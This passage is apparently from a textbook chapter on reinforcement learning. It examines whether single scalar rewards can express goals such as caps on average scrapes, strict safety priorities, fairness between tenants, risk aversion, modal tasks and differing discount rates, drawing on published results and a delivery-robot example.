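Instead of setting a penalty for each scrape, the manager may set a limit. The robot should then maximize its return while averaging no more than 0.1 scrapes per delivery. The two routes from the wall penalty calculation show the effect of this limit. The returns below exclude any scrape penalty, and parking has a return of 0.

| Plan | Expected return | Expected scrapes | Within the cap? |
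|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 | 0.2 | no |
| Long route | 2 | 0 | yes |
| Each route half the time | 4 | 0.1 | yes |
| Short route half the time, otherwise park | 3 | 0.1 | yes |
| Long route half the time, otherwise park | 1 | 0 | yes |

The robot's best plan is to take each route half the time. Taking the short route more often would exceed the cap, and taking it less often would lower the return.

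No penalty per scrape produces this plan. As before, the short route has the higher return when the penalty is below 20, and the long route does when it is above 20. At exactly 20, both routes and every mixture of them have a return of 2, so the reward doesn't favor taking the short route only half the time. Always taking the short route scores as well as the best plan but causes twice the permitted number of scrapes.

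### Caps and the axioms

Under the cap, the manager ranks the long route above the short one because the short one causes too many scrapes. Now suppose the robot has an even chance of having to stay parked, whichever route she picks. Both plans are then within the cap, and she prefers the one with the short route because it returns 3 and the other returns 1. Adding the same chance of the same outcome to both options has reversed her preference, which violates the independence axiom.

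Continuity fails too. She ranks the half-and-half plan above the long route, and the long route above the short one. Continuity therefore requires some gamble between the half-and-half plan and the short route to be exactly as good to her as the long route. But the half-and-half plan already uses up the whole cap, so any added chance of the short route exceeds it and makes the gamble worse than the long route. With no added chance, the gamble is just the half-and-half plan, which she prefers to the long route, so no gamble is exactly as good.

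Bowling and colleagues work through a similar pair of examples to answer the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, who presented caps in 2020 as a challenge to the reward hypothesis. They conclude that goals with caps don't always meet the conditions for being expressed as a reward.

The manager could defend her goal by comparing it to a repainting budget. A parked robot leaves some of its scrape allowance unused, and she is happy to use that on the short route. But a budget limits the scrapes that actually happen, say to three a month, rather than the average expected in advance. She can score whole months, with a heavy deduction for a fourth scrape. Such scores satisfy the four older axioms, so a single reward can express them if the state includes the number of scrapes so far, but extra memory doesn't let a single reward express a cap on the average.

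### Training with a cap

Designers can still train with a price if the software keeps adjusting it. The software starts with any price, trains the robot for a while, counts the scrapes and updates the price:

new price = old price + k × (average scrapes − 0.1)

Here k sets the size of the adjustment, and the price never falls below zero. Engineers call this the *Lagrangian method*. Suppose k is 10 and the price starts at 0.5. The robot takes the short route and causes 0.2 scrapes per delivery, so the price rises by 1 each round until it reaches 20.5. The robot then switches to the long route and causes no scrapes, so the price falls to 19.5. From then on, the robot alternates between the routes. Over many rounds, it averages 0.1 scrapes per delivery and a return of 4, the same as the best plan.

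The robot still follows only one route when training stops. To get the best plan, the designer has to keep a policy from each kind of round and let the robot pick one at random before each delivery.

OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2019, supports this approach. It reports unsafe contacts separately from the reward, so a designer can limit them without choosing a weight for them. Overman and Bayati's 2026 method, described earlier, similarly adjusts its penalty weight while a system is in use. In both cases the agent maximises an ordinary reward at any given moment, but none of these rewards alone expresses the goal.

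### Never trade safety for time

Suppose a gas pipe runs along the short route, so a scrape there could kill somebody. The manager now wants the robot to compare plans by safety first, and by return only if they are equally safe. This ranking is called *lexicographic* because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

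A strict priority violates continuity. Suppose a designer gives avoiding explosions strict priority over making deliveries. She prefers a delivery to parking, and parking to an explosion. Continuity requires that some gamble between a delivery and an explosion be exactly as good to her as parking, but she considers any gamble with a chance of an explosion worse than parking, however small the chance.

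The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that preferences satisfying the other three older axioms, but not necessarily continuity, still have an expected utility in the form of a list of numbers compared in order. His theorem doesn't give the length of the list. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) settles the length for a single kind of disaster by adding the *Safety First* axiom, which requires that any chance of the disaster, however small, make a plan worse than every safe plan. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough. The first is the probability of safety minus 1, and the second is an ordinary utility.

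If past events also never change which of two futures is better, the robot can calculate both numbers step by step. The safety number of a run equals that of its remaining steps. The utility is

p × r + γ × (utility of the remaining steps)

where r is the reward for the current step and p is the probability that the remaining steps are safe. A step worth 10 points that comes before a 10% risk of an explosion therefore counts as only 9.

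Strict priorities are easier to work with than caps in one respect. Under a cap, the best policy may have to choose at random, and it may depend on where the run starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under a lexicographic goal there is always a best policy with one fixed action per state, whatever the starting point. They attribute the difference to independence, which caps violate and strict priorities don't. (Their proof assumes that every number in the list is discounted, while the safety number above isn't.)

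A large penalty can work like a strict priority in a building the designer knows. At 1,000 points per scrape, the robot takes the short route for its extra 4 points only if the added risk is below 0.4%. If no two routes have risks that close, it chooses as it would under the strict priority. But the penalty still ranks some imperfect policies differently. Under the strict priority, a robot that takes the short route once in a thousand trips and the long route otherwise is worse than a parked robot. At 1,000 points per scrape, it has a return of about 1.8, compared with 0 for the parked robot. With a larger penalty, the same disagreement arises for a robot that takes the short route even more rarely.

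In this example, weighing risk against deliveries seems closer to what people want than giving safety strict priority. If parking is perfectly safe and the safest drive carries a one-in-a-billion risk, a robot that puts safety strictly first never delivers anything. A manager who lets the robot drive at all has accepted some risk in exchange for deliveries. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic goals are appropriate only where nobody would trade one objective for the other, and that such cases may be less common in practice. A more plausible case for a lexicographic goal is a robot that should first maximize its probability of reaching its goal, and then get there as quickly as possible without lowering that probability.

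### Averaging first or scoring first

Skalse and Abate consider goals with several objectives, where each objective has its own expected return and a rule combines these returns into a ranking of all policies. They prove that a single Markov reward can give the same ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Such a reward therefore cannot express caps, strict priorities or the rule of making the lowest return as high as possible, except in trivial cases, such as a cap that every policy meets.

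For example, a law firm and a design studio share the robot. If it works for one of them all day, that tenant gets 10 jobs done and the other gets none. If it divides its day between them, it loses time travelling between them and each tenant gets only 4 jobs done. The manager wants the tenant who gets less to get as much as possible.

| Plan | Law firm | Studio | Average over days, then take the lower | Take the lower each day, then average |
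|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm every day | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Studio every day | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss each morning | 5 on average | 5 on average | 5 | 0 |
| Divide each day | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If she averages first, the coin toss is the best plan. But no matter how much the robot remembers, no reward can rank the coin toss above both of the plans it mixes, because its expected return is halfway between theirs.

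If she scores each day first, dividing the day is the best plan. No weighted sum of jobs picks that plan either. With weights that add up to 1, dividing the day scores 4, while the better of the one-tenant plans scores at least 5. But a reward that gives the robot a point whenever the smaller of the two job counts goes up does pick it. For example, if the law firm has had two jobs today and the studio one, the robot earns a point for the studio's next job but not for the law firm's. This reward requires the state to include both counts.

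Researchers call averaging first the *scalarised expected return* and scoring first the *expected scalarised return*. Scoring first maximises the expected utility of whole runs, so a single reward can always express it if that reward may depend on the whole history. Averaging first generally breaks an axiom of expected utility unless the scoring rule is a weighted sum.

### Avoiding risk

People often prefer a reliable result to a slightly better average. One way to express this is to subtract a penalty for *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent a payoff of 0 or 1, and then the agent chooses a further 0 or 1. Suppose the two first payoffs are equally likely and the penalty is 3 times the variance.

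| Choice | Total | Mean | Variance | Mean − 3 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Take the opposite of the first payoff | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

For any penalty above 2 times the variance, the best choice is the opposite of the first payoff. An agent that doesn't remember the first payoff can't make that choice. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the goal violates their fifth axiom and needs a richer state.

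Memory makes the best policy possible, but no reward can reproduce the whole ranking, because variance also depends on averaging first. With a variance penalty of 3, the manager ranks a certain 1 above a coin toss between 1 and 2. If each option has an even chance of being replaced by a certain 2, their scores become 0.75 and about 1.19, so her preference reverses. Her original preference was already strange, since the coin toss never yields less than 1. Likewise, the best policy in the table turns down a free point whenever the first payoff was 1. Changing this goal is more sensible than looking for a reward that fits it.

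A better way to express caution is to use a utility function that rises more slowly as the total reward grows. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5. But if utility is the square root of the total, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of only 1.66.

They prove that no Markov reward can produce such a utility from an existing return. If two rewards use the same fixed discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all conceivable runs the same way, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This rules out a square root and the other standard formulas for risk aversion.

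The right choice depends on how many points the agent already has. An agent with 0 points should take the certain 5. An agent with 100 points should take the gamble, because the average of √111 and √100 is slightly more than √105. If the state includes the running total, the reward for each step can be the increase in the square root of that total, which solves the problem. Skalse and Abate also mention environments where the state already reveals the whole past, but a reward built for one of those environments would fail in others.

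An agent with one kind of risk aversion doesn't need to track its running total. Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, consider the utility 1 − 2^(−λw), where w is the total and λ sets the degree of caution. Each step that earns x points multiplies 2^(−λw) by 2^(−λx), so the agent can multiply step by step instead of adding. The same utility fits the Markov reward theorem if each step has a reward of 1 − 2^(−λx) and a discount factor of 2^(−λx). With λ = 1, three steps that earn 1 point each then return 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875, which equals 1 − 2⁻³. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because they assume one fixed discount factor.

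Steps that lose points are harder to handle, because their factors are above 1 and the theorem doesn't allow discounts above 1. Products can also grow without limit. In an example from Baier and colleagues, an agent leaves a state with probability one half at each step, and every visit triples the product. The agent makes only two visits on average, but the expected product is infinite.

Designers can also leave the rewards alone and replace the sum. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, show that software can calculate many other summaries of a run one reward at a time. For the worst moment of a run, the rule is

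worst(run) = the lower of r and γ × worst(remaining steps)

To compute the mean, the software keeps a count and a sum. Tang and colleagues adapted several standard learning algorithms to such rules without enlarging the state, and tested them on tasks that included choosing investments. A designer who cares about the worst moment can therefore keep a reward table whose numbers have a clear meaning. The variance Tang and colleagues use is between steps within one run, however, not between runs as in the payoff example.

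### What the robot could have done

"Always be able to get back to the mail room" is a reasonable instruction about what the robot could do, and it doesn't require the robot to go back. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind *modal*. Their reward for such a task takes an extra input, the rules by which the environment moves from one state to the next.

Suppose the storeroom door locks behind the robot on one floor but opens from both sides on another. A penalty for entering the storeroom would suit the first floor but be wrong on the second. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, some ordinary reward matches a modal task in each environment, but no single ordinary reward matches it in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment.

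The author could add the type of lock to the state, and one table would then cover both doors. But she would also have to think of every other way to get stuck. Skalse and Abate object that listing all the states with no way back requires detailed knowledge of the environment, whereas people use reinforcement learning mostly for environments they don't know.

Relative reachability and AUP, the two penalties for side effects described earlier, are modal too, because both depend on what the agent could still achieve. They show that an agent can pursue a modal task with one number per step, as long as software computes that number from a model of the environment. A modal task therefore rules out a fixed reward table but not scalar rewards.

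Modal tasks also fall outside the argument of Bowling and colleagues, who define goals as preferences about what happens. If the robot fetches a box and never tries to leave the storeroom, what happens may be the same with either lock. A manager who cares about the lock is probably thinking of days when the robot will need to get out, and an ordinary reward could capture some of her concern if training included such days. Skalse and Abate caution against relying on this because a simulator may underestimate a danger. A robot that avoids risky states will cope with that error better than one that avoids only the accidents it saw in training.

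### People with different patience

Suppose the robot has time for one more job, worth 1 unit to the law firm or 2 units to the studio. The law firm is patient and multiplies a job's value by 0.9 for each step of delay, while the studio multiplies it by 0.5. The manager adds up their values, so the robot should do whichever job is worth more.

| Delay in steps | Value to the law firm | Value to the studio | Robot should serve |
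|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | studio |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | studio |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.5 | law firm |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.25 | law firm |

A robot that plans three steps ahead will therefore decide to serve the law firm. When the time comes, the delay is 0, and by the same calculation the robot will decide to serve the studio.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that combining objectives with different discount factors can end badly even for one person with two objectives. In its example, play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever has a total value of 3, and playing forever has a total value of 1. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, for a total of 3.2. But tomorrow the same plan is best again, so the person plays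 every day and gets the lowest of the three totals.

Pitis then proves that no fixed way of combining such preferences avoids the problem. The theorem asks for four things:

- The preferences of each person and of the group satisfy the older axioms.
- Today's preference about tomorrow's action is the same as tomorrow's preference about it.
- If everyone is indifferent between two plans, so is the group.
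- The method works for any individual preferences, including different discount factors, and everybody's preferences have some influence.

No method meets all four requirements if there are at least three policies and none is a mixture of the other two. An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that the axioms and the rule about indifference force the group's value to be a weighted sum of the two people's values, say with weights w₁ and w₂. Each person discounts the future by their own factor, γ₁ or γ₂, so today's plan for tomorrow weighs the two people in the ratio w₁γ₁ to w₂γ₂. Tomorrow's decision uses the ratio w₁ to w₂, which is the same only if the discount factors are equal.

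Changing the weights over time solves this problem. At each step, the software multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor, so the state must include one extra number per person. After three steps, the law firm's weight is 0.73 and the studio's is 0.125. The studio's job now counts as 2 × 0.125 = 0.25, so the robot keeps to its plan.

This makes the robot consistent but not very fair to the studio. After ten steps, the studio's 2-unit job counts for less than 1% of the law firm's 1-unit job, however much the studio wants it by then. The initial preferences determine everything that follows, and Pitis argues that a generation shouldn't have to carry out its ancestors' wishes. His compromise, *historical discounting*, gradually moves the weights back towards people's current preferences. He tested it on a variant of the work example in which the person comes to value occasional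 play. Full consistency gave the first day's plan a value of 3.2. One compromise setting reduced this only to about 3.1 and let the person play every tenth day later on. A designer still has to decide how quickly old preferences should lose their influence.

### The "Reward is enough" dispute

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton claimed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a scalar reward can explain intelligence and all its abilities. They wrote that such a reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases and preferred a general solution.

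A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), argued against scalar rewards. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley summarise the case in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (artificial general intelligence). They recommend giving the agent a separate reward for each objective, along with a function that measures how much the user values each combination of rewards.

Vamplew and colleagues base part of their case on a thought experiment in *Reward is enough*, in which an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. Silver and his co-authors pointed out that this agent might develop many skills and might even found a pebble-collecting company. Vamplew and colleagues consider the agent dangerous because it pursues one simple objective without limit. But the danger comes from everything the reward leaves out, and a designer can leave the same things out of a list of rewards or include them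 in a single one.

Their argument about weights is stronger. Some policies, such as the divided day, are not the best under any set of weights. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that another formula can solve this, but say that the agent then gets no reward until the end of the run and needs all its running totals in the state. They are right about the running totals, but the delay is avoidable, because the agent can be rewarded for each change in the score as it happens, as with the point for raising the smaller job count.

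They also give practical reasons to keep the rewards separate. An agent that has learned how its actions affect each objective can adapt quickly when people's priorities change, whereas an agent with one combined reward has to learn again. Separate rewards also let an agent explain a choice by saying, for example, that a detour took a few seconds longer but halved the risk of a collision. These advantages apply even if a suitable single reward exists. Keeping rewards separate takes more computation, and the software for it is less mature.

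*The Reward Hypothesis is False* claims to disprove the hypothesis with goals that involve several objectives, risk or what the agent could have done. Bowling and colleagues accept that lists of rewards can express more goals than single rewards, but reply that the additional goals violate at least one axiom.

Those who defend scalar rewards are right about goals that score whole runs. A monthly scrape budget, the divided day and the square-root utility can each be expressed as a single reward once the state records enough, and changing weights make a single reward possible for tenants with different patience. These examples support scalar rewards in general, but not simple weighted sums.

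The other side is right about caps on averages, strict priorities and the coin toss between tenants. These goals break an axiom, but how much that matters depends on the goal. Breaking an axiom is a good reason to reconsider a variance penalty that makes an agent refuse free points. It is a weaker objection to the coin toss, because a manager who would rather toss a coin than always favour one tenant isn't obviously confused.

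Scalar rewards also work poorly when people can't say which of two runs is better. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer "I can't compare these", a response that preference learning usually discards. They treat this answer as evidence that objectives conflict, and they drop the completeness axiom, the assumption that any two runs can be compared. Their model gives each run one utility per objective and extends the Bradley–Terry model to four possible answers. The score for "can't compare" grows as the objectives conflict more over which run is better.

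The table shows the model's probabilities for two objectives, speed and safety, with one choice of the model's constants. The left column gives run A's advantage over run B on each objective.

| A's lead in speed and safety | A is better | B is better | Equally good | Can't compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 3 and −3 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |

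An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that adds up the two objectives gives 50% for A in both of the last two rows, so it can't distinguish a tie from a conflict. Representing that difference makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a *convex* error function, which would have no false minima, so the software may settle on a poor fit. They also assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are.

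The learned utilities produce a set of policies, each better than the others in some respect, and somebody still has to choose one. If the manager can choose easily, and would choose consistently in other buildings, a single reward may capture her trade-off. "Can't compare" can also mean that the question was unclear or that she hadn't seen enough of the two runs. Drago and colleagues set those cases aside, so a designer would have to check for them before adding another objective.
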